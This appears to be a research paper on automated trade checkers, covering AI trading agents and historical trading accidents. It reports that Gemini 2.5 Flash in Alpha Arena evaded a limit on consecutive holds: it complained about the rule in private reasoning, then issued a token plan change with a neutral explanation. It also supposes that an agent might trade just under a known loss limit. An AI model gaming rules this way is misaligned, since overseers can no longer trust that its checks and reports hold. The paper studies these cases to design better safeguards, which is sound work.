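Code caught the faults visible in a single message. An infinite price is wrong in any market, and an analysis that the program can't read shouldn't lead to a trade. The operator caught faults in which each part looked normal on its own. To find these automatically, a checker would have to compare the agent's records with the broker's, or test whether monitoring was running.

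AllPath's value limits never block the sale of an option position, but that exemption doesn't help if the only route to the broker is broken. In one incident, selling the options required an outside program that had disappeared, and 18 attempts failed before the sales went through. The system had sold the related stock two and a half hours earlier.

The error in these records that most resembles the misreadings a checker should catch is a percentage entered as a decimal. A limit on the weight of Nvidia shares was set to 12 instead of 0.12, so it had no effect. The nightly review proposed a correction, and the operator approved it.

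A line of code that rejects any position-weight limit above 1 could also have found this inconsistency, but nobody had written one. The language model found it without a specific rule. The same nightly review later added the 11 rules that the operator removed, so a model may be useful for checking units without being reliable at judging strategy.

These records show that such faults occur, but not how often they would occur elsewhere. The only operator was the first author, and no real money was at risk. A person with savings in the account might watch more closely or override the checks more often. The emergency rule for large losses never triggered, so nobody knows how well it works. The market also changed between the two periods, so it is hard to say whether automatic changes did better or worse than approved ones.

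### Misreadings in Alpha Arena

The bitcoin trade came from Alpha Arena, a contest that ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025 and covered six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes, each model received the latest prices, indicators and account figures, but no news, and chose its position sizes and borrowing. Nof1's account of the design describes no independent checker between the models and the exchange, although positions could close automatically at profit targets.

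The clearest misreading occurred in the early trials, when several models read price lists backwards. In the data behind the bitcoin trade, the ten recent prices rise from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50, so reading them backwards would turn a $256 rise into a fall. A test of the feed would not catch this error because the numbers are all correct, and neither would a check that every number the model cites appears in its input.

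A checker could detect the error by asking the model for the latest price in the list and comparing it with the current price, which appears separately in the data. Nof1 instead reversed the lists, and the live prompt states their order in capital letters. Nof1 doesn't report how often the misreading occurred or which models made it.

In another trial, a model got around a rule without breaking it. Nof1 temporarily limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. When the model reached the limit, its private reasoning included complaints about the rule. The model then issued a command to set a new trading plan, gave a neutral explanation, and went back to holding. A checker that counted consecutive holds would have found no violation. The rule was probably a bad one, since holding is often right, but an agent could avoid a useful rule in the same way.

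The models' stated confidence did not help find errors either. Each decision came with a confidence score from 0 to 1, but Nof1 found that the scores seemed unrelated to trading performance. Qwen 3 regularly gave the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest, so a gate that approved high-scoring orders would mostly have favoured Qwen 3.

Four of the six models lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025). GPT-5 finished with $4,126 of its $10,000 and Grok with $4,208. Nof1's founder said publicly that language models handle numerical time series poorly, and that the contest had given them only this kind of data. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that most systems in a later series of such contests lost money, traded too much, and made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

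These losses are a poor measure of how often the models misread data, because borrowing magnified every bad trade and, in early trials, fees wiped out many small gains. A model can also read every number correctly and still predict the price wrongly, which no sanity check can prevent.

A loss limit doesn't need to identify the cause of the losses. If a checker had closed GPT-5's positions and stopped it from trading when its account fell to $8,000, almost $3,900 would have been saved, provided the positions could be sold near the market price at the time. The same limit might have halted another model just before its account recovered.

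## Accidents in which checks missed the error or were overridden

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

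Knight's order router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm began installing new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the old code, so Power Peg kept sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

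An internal system at Knight began sending the first warnings at about 8:01 a.m., in e-mails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them.

After the open, Knight's router kept trading for 212 small customer orders that had already been filled. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a $3.15 billion short position.

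One of Knight's checks kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best quote, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open, as these 212 had. Another part of the system recorded that the orders had been completely filled but didn't send that information to the router. A monitoring screen showed the positions growing, and senior staff saw them at the open. But the screen didn't display the $2 million limit, raised no alerts, lagged in heavy trading and couldn't block an order.

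If the positions grew at a steady rate, a working limit would have acted almost immediately:

Growth: $6.65 billion / 45 minutes ≈ $148 million a minute

Time to reach $2 million: about 0.8 seconds

A limit that tight might have caused many false halts at a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which allowed incoming orders to activate Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router first would have lost the firm some legitimate business, but it was losing about $10 million a minute.

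An earlier accident at Knight more closely resembled a misread signal. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added the test data to a checklist. The SEC found that the firm still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) called its first under the market access rule.

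### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The UK's two financial regulators describe the morning almost minute by minute in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth $7,684.40. The trader then checked the size in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. The feed for that price was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

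A rule requiring positive prices would have rejected the −1. Without it, the missing data made the error look like confirmation that the order was right.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings. Some came from hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once. A second box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows what happened to the basket.

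| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader loaded them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped only part of the basket because they tested each stock separately. They cancelled any single-stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the average order was worth only about $1.3 billion. A limit of $2 billion per stock allows a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion.

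Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket. London had only a soft block on the total, set at $100 million, and the missing feed weakened that too. The software could not calculate the order's size, so it showed the warning "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" means the value of the basket). In effect, the check failed open, because a click was enough to send the order on.

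Another control suspended orders in a stock if its price moved 15% after they arrived. The limit had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because of the pandemic's price swings. That probably prevented many false halts at the time, but nobody reviewed the limit afterwards. The control suspended eight orders on 2 May, and the FCA found that the 5% limit would have suspended more.

The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed the monitoring to another desk at 8:48. Within six seconds of the start of trading, that desk's screen showed 284 alerts for orders above $25 million each. The desk didn't pass them on. As share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. One broad European index dropped just over 4% in five minutes. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an e-mail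 at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of $1.075 billion. The cancellation went through at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million on them. The loss could have been far larger if the trader hadn't chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day.

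### Why 711 warnings were weaker than one

The warning box showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through 39 more screens to read every warning. Reading them all at two seconds a line would take about 24 minutes. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom. The box also looked much the same whether an order had 18 problems or 711.

Traders were used to seeing the warning box. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed the box and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader said the box often appeared because of problems with market data and limit prices. Citigroup's auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

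By Bayes' theorem, a warning that correct orders often trigger is weak evidence of an error. Suppose one basket in 10,000 contains a serious error, and every faulty basket triggers the box. If 1% of correct baskets also trigger it, a warning means the chance of an error is about 1%. If half of them do, the chance is only 1 in 5,000, and a trader who always clicks through will almost always be right. The regulators don't give the real rates, but a trader who sees the box often can hardly treat each warning as an emergency.

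The number of warnings didn't help either, because most of the 711 had the same cause. A single warning that compared the basket's total value with that of the desk's usual basket would have been harder to dismiss.

Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup's London desk had a hard block at $4 billion on the whole basket and a lower limit of $250 million on each stock. These would stop the same accident, but if a trader meant to sell $58 million, they would still let through an order 50 times too large as long as no single stock exceeded its limit. To catch mistakes of that size, the desk still relies on its other limits and on someone reading the warnings.

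In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks that duplicated others. A software bug also disabled the check for repeated orders. In May, the system generated more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because the disabled check couldn't alert Citigroup's monitoring teams.

### Mizuho Securities, December 2005

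On 8 December 2005, an employee of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing firm making its stock-market debut, for ¥610,000, but instead offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. Japan Times Weekly reported that a warning appeared on the screen, but the employee continued.

A limit on the order's stated value would have missed this mistake, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change their product:

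Intended order: 1 share × ¥610,000 = ¥610,000

Actual order: 610,000 shares × ¥1 = ¥610,000

A checker has to use the market price instead. Even at ¥572,000, the lowest price the exchange would allow that day, 610,000 shares came to about ¥349 billion. A checker could also compare the order with the number of shares in existence. Mizuho had offered 41 times as many J-Com shares as existed, according to CBS News, and the exchange processed the order anyway.

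The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors And Concerned Parties* (2005) puts the order at 9:27 a.m., when the displayed bid was ¥672,000. The first trades took place at that price, which set the day's lower limit at ¥572,000. The exchange's system then changed the price of the remaining shares from ¥1 to ¥572,000 and kept selling them.

This price limit kept Mizuho from selling at ¥1, but it also exposed a software fault. While matching buy orders kept arriving, the system could not cancel an order whose price it had adjusted. Mizuho noticed the mistake within 85 seconds and tried four times to cancel, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005), though CBS News reported three attempts. The exchange first blamed Mizuho for entering the cancellation incorrectly, then admitted that its own system was at fault.

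A checker that didn't wait for confirmation of the cancellation would have recorded the order as withdrawn while the exchange was still selling.

The error cost Mizuho ¥40 billion, according to The Japan Times (2005). Mizuho sued the exchange for about ¥41.5 billion, and a court awarded it ¥10.7 billion. When the Tokyo High Court upheld the award, its presiding judge held the exchange responsible for failing to suspend trading promptly, The Japan Times (2013) reported. The dispute then went to the Supreme Court. The Tokyo Stock Exchange announced in its *Notice Regarding Incidental Final Appeal* (2013) that it had decided to file an incidental appeal, which attaches to the other side's appeal.

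### Venus Protocol, May 2022

Venus is a blockchain lending service. Users deposit one cryptocurrency as security and borrow others, and the price of the deposit determines how much they can borrow. In May 2022, Venus took the price of LUNA, a collapsing cryptocurrency, from a feed run by the company Chainlink.

According to Venus Protocol's post-mortem, Chainlink's LUNA price feed hit a price floor at about 9:20 UTC on 12 May, and Chainlink suspended it at $0.107. The market price kept falling, but Venus still accepted LUNA at $0.107. The Venus team noticed the gap four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about one cent. They paused the whole protocol at about 15:15, almost six hours after the feed had stopped.

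Anyone could buy LUNA at the market price and borrow against it at the old price. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) quotes Venus's first statement that two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million.

Value at the feed's price: 230 million × $0.107 ≈ $24.6 million

Value at the market price: 230 million × $0.01 = $2.3 million

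The borrowers could keep the $13.5 million and abandon a deposit worth $2.3 million. Venus later put its shortfall at about $14.2 million.

Chainlink said a circuit breaker for minimum values had stopped the feed, according to AMBCrypto's *How a ‘price discrepancy’ resulted in millions lost from DeFi protocols* (2022). A minimum makes some sense because a false price near zero could make sound loans look unsecured. But the breaker stopped only the feed, and lending continued at the last price. Similarly, a product based on the VIX futures index kept publishing a frozen value in February 2018.

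To prevent this, a feed can mark its value as invalid when a safeguard stops it, and the trading or lending system can refuse to use marked values. The refusal matters more, because a lender can't rely on every supplier to send the mark. Venus could also have checked the price itself. A jump test would have missed the problem because the price stayed at $0.107, but an age test or a second source would have revealed it. A rule that treats any value close to the feed's minimum as missing would also have worked. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* gives that minimum as $0.10, so the rule would have to cover values slightly above it too.

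Venus planned to add most of this. If a feed stopped updating or its price differed too much from others, operators would get an alert and the protocol would switch to a second feed. If there was no second feed, the protocol would pause only the affected market. The pause in May had stopped every market on Venus, including those with correct prices.

The pause still prevented a much larger loss. Blizz Finance, a smaller lender with the same weakness, lost all of the roughly $8.3 million it held, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*.

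### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

Lobstar Wilde, a language-model agent, was meant to give away a few hundred dollars in cryptocurrency but gave away its whole holding of one token. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it a social-media account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

The developer, writing as pashpashpash, gives the fullest explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a limit of 200 characters, and he had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed its habit of buying tokens and giving them to people who asked for money. But it didn't recover the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens, because it had never saved this to a file.

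A user then asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, worth about $320, and said it was for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of its own token and checked its balance. The check correctly showed 52 million tokens, but the agent mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent it all to the user.

Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have caught it:

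tokens bought = balance after − balance before

Code could have calculated this difference and blocked any larger transfer. Pash mentions checking the balance before and after a transaction as a useful precaution. A cap of, say, $500 on each gift would also have worked, without depending on the agent's memory. The check had to come before the transfer because a blockchain payment is very hard to reverse.

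There are other explanations of what went wrong. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* says that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, 1,000 times as many. ForkLog reports that the agent later wrote that it had meant to send $4. Pash's version seems the most likely because it explains why the agent sent exactly what it held, whereas a misplaced decimal point would match the full balance only by coincidence. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for a mistake without any record of the cause.

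The size of the loss is also uncertain. Pash puts it at about $450,000, while ForkLog and Finance Magnates value the tokens at about $250,000. The recipient could reportedly sell them for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers. A checker that values a holding at its last traded price can therefore greatly overstate what the holding would sell for.

### What the accidents have in common

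In all five accidents, the information needed to find the error was available before most of the damage was done, or one more simple check could have provided it.

| Accident | First available sign | When trading or lending stopped | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 8:01, e-mails about the old code | About 10:15 | Over $460 million |
| Citigroup | 8:54, true value in other fields | 9:10 | $48 million |
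| Mizuho Securities | Warning before the order at 9:27 | Cancellations failed | ¥40 billion |
| Venus Protocol | 9:20, the feed stopped | About 15:15 | $14.2 million |
| Lobstar Wilde | Token balance before the purchase | Nothing stopped the transfer | $250,000 to $450,000 on paper |

Simple comparisons would have revealed the errors, such as subtracting one balance from another or comparing the shares sent with the shares ordered. None of them requires a second language model. Usually, the comparison was not connected to a halt. At Knight, Citigroup and Mizuho, a person had to notice a message and act on it. At Venus, too, a person had to notice the gap and then pause the protocol.

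These signs are easier to find after an accident than before. Knight's 97 e-mails look important now because investigators know what they meant. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar e-mails on ordinary days, so nobody can calculate from it how many false halts Knight would have had if every such e-mail had stopped the router.

### Why known accidents are a poor guide to frequency

A list of accidents can't show how often checks fail, because it leaves out the errors they caught. Suppose trading systems make 1,000 serious errors in a year. Whether checks catch 990 of them or only 500, a check failed or was missing for every error that gets through, so the accident reports would show the same pattern.

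The reports also leave out most small failures. The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice describes three earlier incidents at Citigroup between 2018 and 2021, one of which cost $2.7 million and another very little. They appear as background to the 2022 accident and might otherwise have stayed private. Knight's loss from test data became public in a similar way.

These five cases also span more than 20 years and very different systems. Only one involves a language model, which misread its own balance while giving money away. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about how often such models misread market data. Some misreadings would never appear on a list of accidents. For example, if an agent overestimates volatility and buys far too little stock, its owner will probably see only a disappointing return.

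## Halts that caused harm in real markets

On 6 May 2010, automatic checks stopped many US trading firms' systems at about the same time, leaving so few buyers that some shares sold for a cent. Exchange-wide halts have also done harm, although their effect is usually hard to separate from the effect of the panic that triggered them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a staff report from the US derivatives and securities regulators, describes a very large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders were soon passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume. The program measured this volume correctly and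 sold faster in response, although few lasting buyers were left.

By about 2:45 the fall had spread to individual stocks. Market makers in those stocks had built their systems to pause automatically when prices moved beyond a preset limit or when the data looked wrong. According to the staff report, as quoted in testimony to the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, firms named data integrity as their "number one concern".

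Each pause made sense for the firm that made it. A sudden fall in prices might be a fault in the data feed. If the fall was real, exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm with a purchase but without the sale meant to offset it. Someone else might also know something the firm didn't. Pausing cost little because these firms typically earn a small fraction of a cent per share. A firm that would have earned a tenth of a cent on each of a million shares gives up $1,000 by pausing. It would lose as much by trading 1,000 shares at a price that was wrong by a dollar, so a halt could be worthwhile even when the alarm was doubtful.

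The lack of buyers hurt other traders, whose orders to sell at any price ran through the remaining bids and reached placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a cent or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

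The firms hadn't agreed on a threshold, and according to the staff report, they used different combinations of signals. But the same fall in prices set off many of their checkers.

### Five seconds in the futures market

Trading in the S&P 500 futures also stopped, and that halt seems to have helped. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused the contract for five seconds after detecting that the next trades would push the price down too far. According to the exchange's owner, CME Group, the market reopened with buyers offering 1,056.50 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of 3.8%.

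The futures exchange halted buyers and sellers together, so new bids could accumulate without being filled. In the stock market, the firms that supplied the bids paused while sellers kept selling. Futures trading also resumed for everyone at once, whereas each firm's pause ended when its own rules or staff allowed.

One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since the selling might have run out anyway. CME Group also points out that nobody disputed or cancelled any trades in its stock-index futures that day, and it calls futures a moderating factor throughout. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but 20,000 stock trades were in fact cancelled that day.

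### Repeated pauses on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic five-minute pauses for single stocks, which later became Limit Up-Limit Down. On 24 August 2015, after sharp market falls in China, these pauses occurred more than a thousand times.

Most of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks. Reports conflict on the number. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products, while Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* counts "more than 1,000" in the same 327. In Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, an SEC commissioner cites an estimate that funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. Since 85% of 1,278 is about 1,090, the larger figure is probably the total for all securities.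 By either count, trading in each affected product stopped at least three times on average.

Funds are vulnerable to halts because their price depends on the prices of the stocks they hold. Normally, if a fund trades below the value of its stocks, professional traders buy the fund and sell the stocks until the gap closes. They can't do this if some of the stocks aren't trading. Suppose a fund's holdings were last worth $100, including $30 of paused stocks that might reopen anywhere between their old price and 20% lower. The fund is worth between $94 and $100, and a cautious buyer will bid less than $94. Some funds did trade far below the value of their holdings that morning, as the SEC's chair told an investor committee.

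The pauses could also delay the recovery. If a fund worth $100 reopens at $80 with a band of 10% on either side, it can't trade above $88 until the band moves, and a quick return towards $100 leads to another pause. After that day, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) proposed changes to the widest bands to allow a smoother recovery. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* also proposed extending a halt until buy and sell orders balanced, which suggests that five minutes was too short for some funds.

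The pauses were only one cause of the day's losses. The SEC staff's research note also examined how the exchanges opened that morning. Financial Advisor reports that the note attributed part of the fall to orders to sell at any price.

### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in under a minute. The futures exchange in Chicago, which many firms used as a reference when quoting currency prices, had paused trading. The BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives the sequence of events to the second.

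| London time | Pound on the Reuters trading platform | Pound futures in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 | Open |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | Pause for 10 seconds |
| 00:07:29 | Still falling | Price reaches its daily floor of $1.2217 |
| 00:07:34 | $1.20, with no buyers left on several platforms | Can't trade below the floor |
| 00:07:41 | Low of $1.1491 | Can't trade below the floor |
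| 00:08 to 00:09 | Between $1.20 and $1.22 | Can't trade below the floor |
| 00:09:29 | Recovering unevenly | Halt for two minutes |
| 00:11:57 | Recovering unevenly | Second pause of 10 seconds |

The futures price could move freely for only 32 seconds of the almost five minutes between the start of the first pause and the end of the last.

Market makers that checked their prices against the futures therefore lost their second source when they most needed it. The BIS lists triggers that make automated firms stop quoting, including losses beyond a limit and inputs that are stale, too wide or far from the market. A frozen futures price can set off all of these except the loss limit. At the low, the pound on Reuters was 6% below the futures floor, so even a check that allowed a large gap between the two prices would have failed.

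In this case the frozen price was closer to the truth. By 00:20 the pound had settled near $1.23, about 2.2% below its starting level. The futures floor was within 1% of that, while the live price of $1.1491 was almost 7% too low. A checker that refused to sell because the sources disagreed would have saved its owner a lot of money, but a market maker that refused to buy for the same reason left sellers with fewer bids.

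How much the futures pause contributed to the fall is uncertain. The gap between buying and selling prices for the pound widened sharply at about 00:07:15, when the pause began, but the pound had also just dropped 1.6% in 12 seconds. The BIS says that nobody can separate the two effects. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, a Bank of England paper, compares the fall with the usual effect of that many sell orders. It finds that the orders explain the early part of the fall but not all of what followed, which "might support" the idea that the pause made it worse.

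There are other explanations for the excess. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, mentions that some firms' staff on duty at that hour had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. Banks also had to sell pounds as the price fell, to offset options they had traded. The BIS estimates that this and customers' standing orders could have led to about £3.5 billion of selling, compared with just over £2 billion of actual trading on Reuters and the futures exchange in those ten minutes. That potential selling levelled off around the prices where the pound stopped falling, so the pound might have fallen a long way even without a trading pause.

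The 2010 futures pause stopped trading in one of the main markets where investors set the level of US share prices. In 2016, the futures exchange handled only about 5% to 10% of trading in the pound, so most sellers kept selling elsewhere. This is probably the main reason similar mechanisms had such different results.

### The wrong price bands of 3 June 2024

On the morning of 3 June 2024, the data feed for NYSE-listed stocks sent out faulty Limit Up-Limit Down bands, the price limits that control trading halts, and trading stopped in about 40 stocks. The feed's operator calculates the bands for each stock, and every US exchange has to apply them. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, worth over $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. NYSE later cancelled the faulty trades.

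The operator, the Consolidated Tape Association, said the problem lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 and might have come from a new software release. It recovered by switching to its backup data centre, which still ran the old version. If it had updated both sites together, the backup would probably have had the same fault.

A checker's limits also need checking, at least when they come from an outside source. Anyone with recent trades can easily check these bands by recomputing the five-minute average and the limits 5% above and below it. The other exchanges couldn't serve as a second source because they had all received the same bands.

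### Comparing pauses with similar moves that ran on

Four dramatic days can't show how pauses usually affect a market. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) studied single-stock pauses on Nasdaq and found that they interrupted price trends but roughly doubled volatility for about half an hour afterwards.

Nasdaq had 1,513 such pauses between June 2010 and June 2014. Hautsch and Horvath studied 195 of them, in 166 stocks that traded often enough to measure volatility every three minutes. Around these pauses, median volatility rose about tenfold to an annualized 600%, equivalent to a typical move of almost 2% a minute. The number of shares on offer near the best price fell by about a quarter and stayed low for at least an hour.

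Volatility would have been high without a pause too, since a violent price move is what starts one. Hautsch and Horvath therefore collected 1,755 moves of more than 5% in five minutes from January 2009 to May 2010, before the rule existed, and matched them to the pauses by stock and direction. The method, called difference-in-differences, computes

effect of the pause = (volatility near the pause − volatility an hour earlier) − (the same difference for a matched move)

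Suppose volatility rises from 60% to 600% around a pause, and from 60% to 330% around a matched price move without a pause. The pause then accounts for 270 of the 540 percentage points, and the stock's ordinary reaction to a large move accounts for the other 270.

Measured this way, volatility was higher than in the matched moves both in the half-hour before the pause and after it. Hautsch and Horvath attribute the earlier rise to the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it, making the halt more likely. They also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

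The comparison group of ordinary moves starts at 5%, so it probably includes milder events than those that triggered halts. The first version of the rule required a price to move 10% from its highest or lowest point of the last five minutes. Limit Up-Limit Down requires a 5% move from a five-minute average, which in a steady fall also takes a drop of about 10%. Milder events have less volatility before and after, so this difference may account for some of the measured harm and some of the apparent magnet effect.

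The same study also found benefits from pauses. Once the rule existed, traders were more willing to bet against an extreme move before any pause began, presumably because they knew a halt would protect them if they were wrong. During the five-minute pause, they could enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place. Their orders quickly settled at a new level, which helped to predict the price after the restart. This suggests that much of the benefit comes early in the pause, which is consistent with the 2010 halt, when five seconds seemed to be enough.

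The earlier research that Hautsch and Horvath review is also divided. Zimmermann found that interruptions on the German exchange Xetra reduced uncertainty about prices. Brogaard and Roshak found that Nasdaq pauses made extreme price moves smaller, but that prices then reacted too little to news. Two other studies, one by Corwin and Lipson and one by Christie and colleagues, found higher volatility and wider price gaps for at least two hours after halts. However, they studied an older kind of halt, which exchange officials called at their discretion and which could last for hours.

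### Circuit breakers that hasten the fall

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a market-wide circuit breaker can push prices down before it halts trading. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from more pessimistic ones. The borrowers need to be able to sell if prices fall, but nobody can sell during a halt, so they reduce their holdings before it starts. The pessimists then have to take over those shares, and they pay less for them.

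As the price nears the limit, this expected drop affects the current price more, which raises volatility and makes the price more likely to hit the limit. In the model, a halt makes investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risks, but it can help if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example of the magnet effect. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large Chinese companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities then suspended the rule.

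The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell when trading resumed had good reason to sell at once. But Chinese shares fell much further that month without the rule in place. The breaker may have sped up the falls on those two days, but it can't have been the main reason people were selling.

A private checker is less exposed to this problem because other traders don't know its limit, but the agent may. A language model told that trading stops at a 3% loss could decide to sell at 2.9%, though nobody seems to have tested whether such models do this. Keeping the limit in the gate's code and out of the prompt avoids this risk.

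### A firm that stops alone

When a firm halts its own trading, its open positions remain exposed because the market keeps moving, whereas an exchange's halt stops trading for everyone. Whether the firm's halt harms it depends largely on whether the price returns to its earlier level.

In October 2016, the pound fell sharply against the dollar and then recovered most of the loss. If a checker had halted a firm holding £1 million at $1.24, and the firm had resumed trading half an hour later with the pound near $1.23, its holding would have lost about $10,000 in value. Selling at the low of about $1.149 would have cost the firm about $91,000.

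In January 2015, Switzerland's central bank gave up its cap on the value of the franc. The franc jumped within minutes, and most of the rise lasted. A firm that had bet against the franc and then halted would have kept a losing position. If that position had been six and a half times the size of the firm's account, like Claude's in the bitcoin trade, a lasting move of just over 15% would have wiped out the account.

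Bhattacharya and Spiegel studied New York trading halts from 1974 to 1988. They found, as Hautsch and Horvath report, that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts caused by news and to reverse after halts caused by an order imbalance. A checker that halts an agent could therefore look for news before deciding whether to let the agent sell.

On the night of the sterling crash, this search would have given the wrong answer. At 00:07:13, ten seconds after the fall began, the Financial Times published an article headed "Hollande demands tough Brexit negotiations". It was bad news for the pound, it came from a respected source, and several news wires repeated it. But the French president had made the remarks earlier that evening, and other websites had already reported them. Checking the timestamps would have helped, because they showed that the fall began before the article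 appeared.

An exchange pause also produces information, because traders keep entering orders and these begin to show the new price. A firm learns nothing about the market from its own private halt unless the checker uses the time to fetch fresh quotes. The firm's advantage is that it can allow some orders and block others, whereas an exchange usually has to treat everyone's orders alike.

### Many checkers with the same limit

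When many firms use the same limit, their checkers can remove all the buyers at once. Suppose 20 firms each buy 1,000 shares of a stock for every 1% its price falls, and each firm's checker stops it from buying after a 5% fall. Once the price has fallen 5%, the market loses buyers for 20,000 shares at each further 1% fall.

Sale of 90,000 shares: 90,000 / 20,000 = 4.5, so the price falls 4.5%

Sale of 110,000 shares: the price falls 5% after 100,000 shares, and nobody buys the other 10,000

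A sale only 22% larger turns an ordinary fall into a market without buyers.

Giving firms different limits would only partly help. If the limits were spread evenly between 2% and 8%, the buyers would still run out after 100,000 shares, because the average firm would buy as much as before. The smaller sale would lower the price by about 5.6% instead of 4.5%. But buying would fade gradually, which would give a seller who watched the price time to slow down, although the program that sold futures in May 2010 did not adjust its selling to the price.

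In this example, a milder response works better than a full stop. If each firm halved its buying after a fall of 5%, the last 10,000 shares would lower the price by another 1%, for a total fall of 6%. Each firm would have to buy only 500 more shares. Some firms did something similar with the pound in 2016 by quoting throughout but with wider spreads.

The restricted state lets a firm that owns shares sell them but not buy more. This is more dangerous than a complete halt when hundreds of agents enter the state together, because they supply many sellers and no buyers, whereas an exchange halt stops both.

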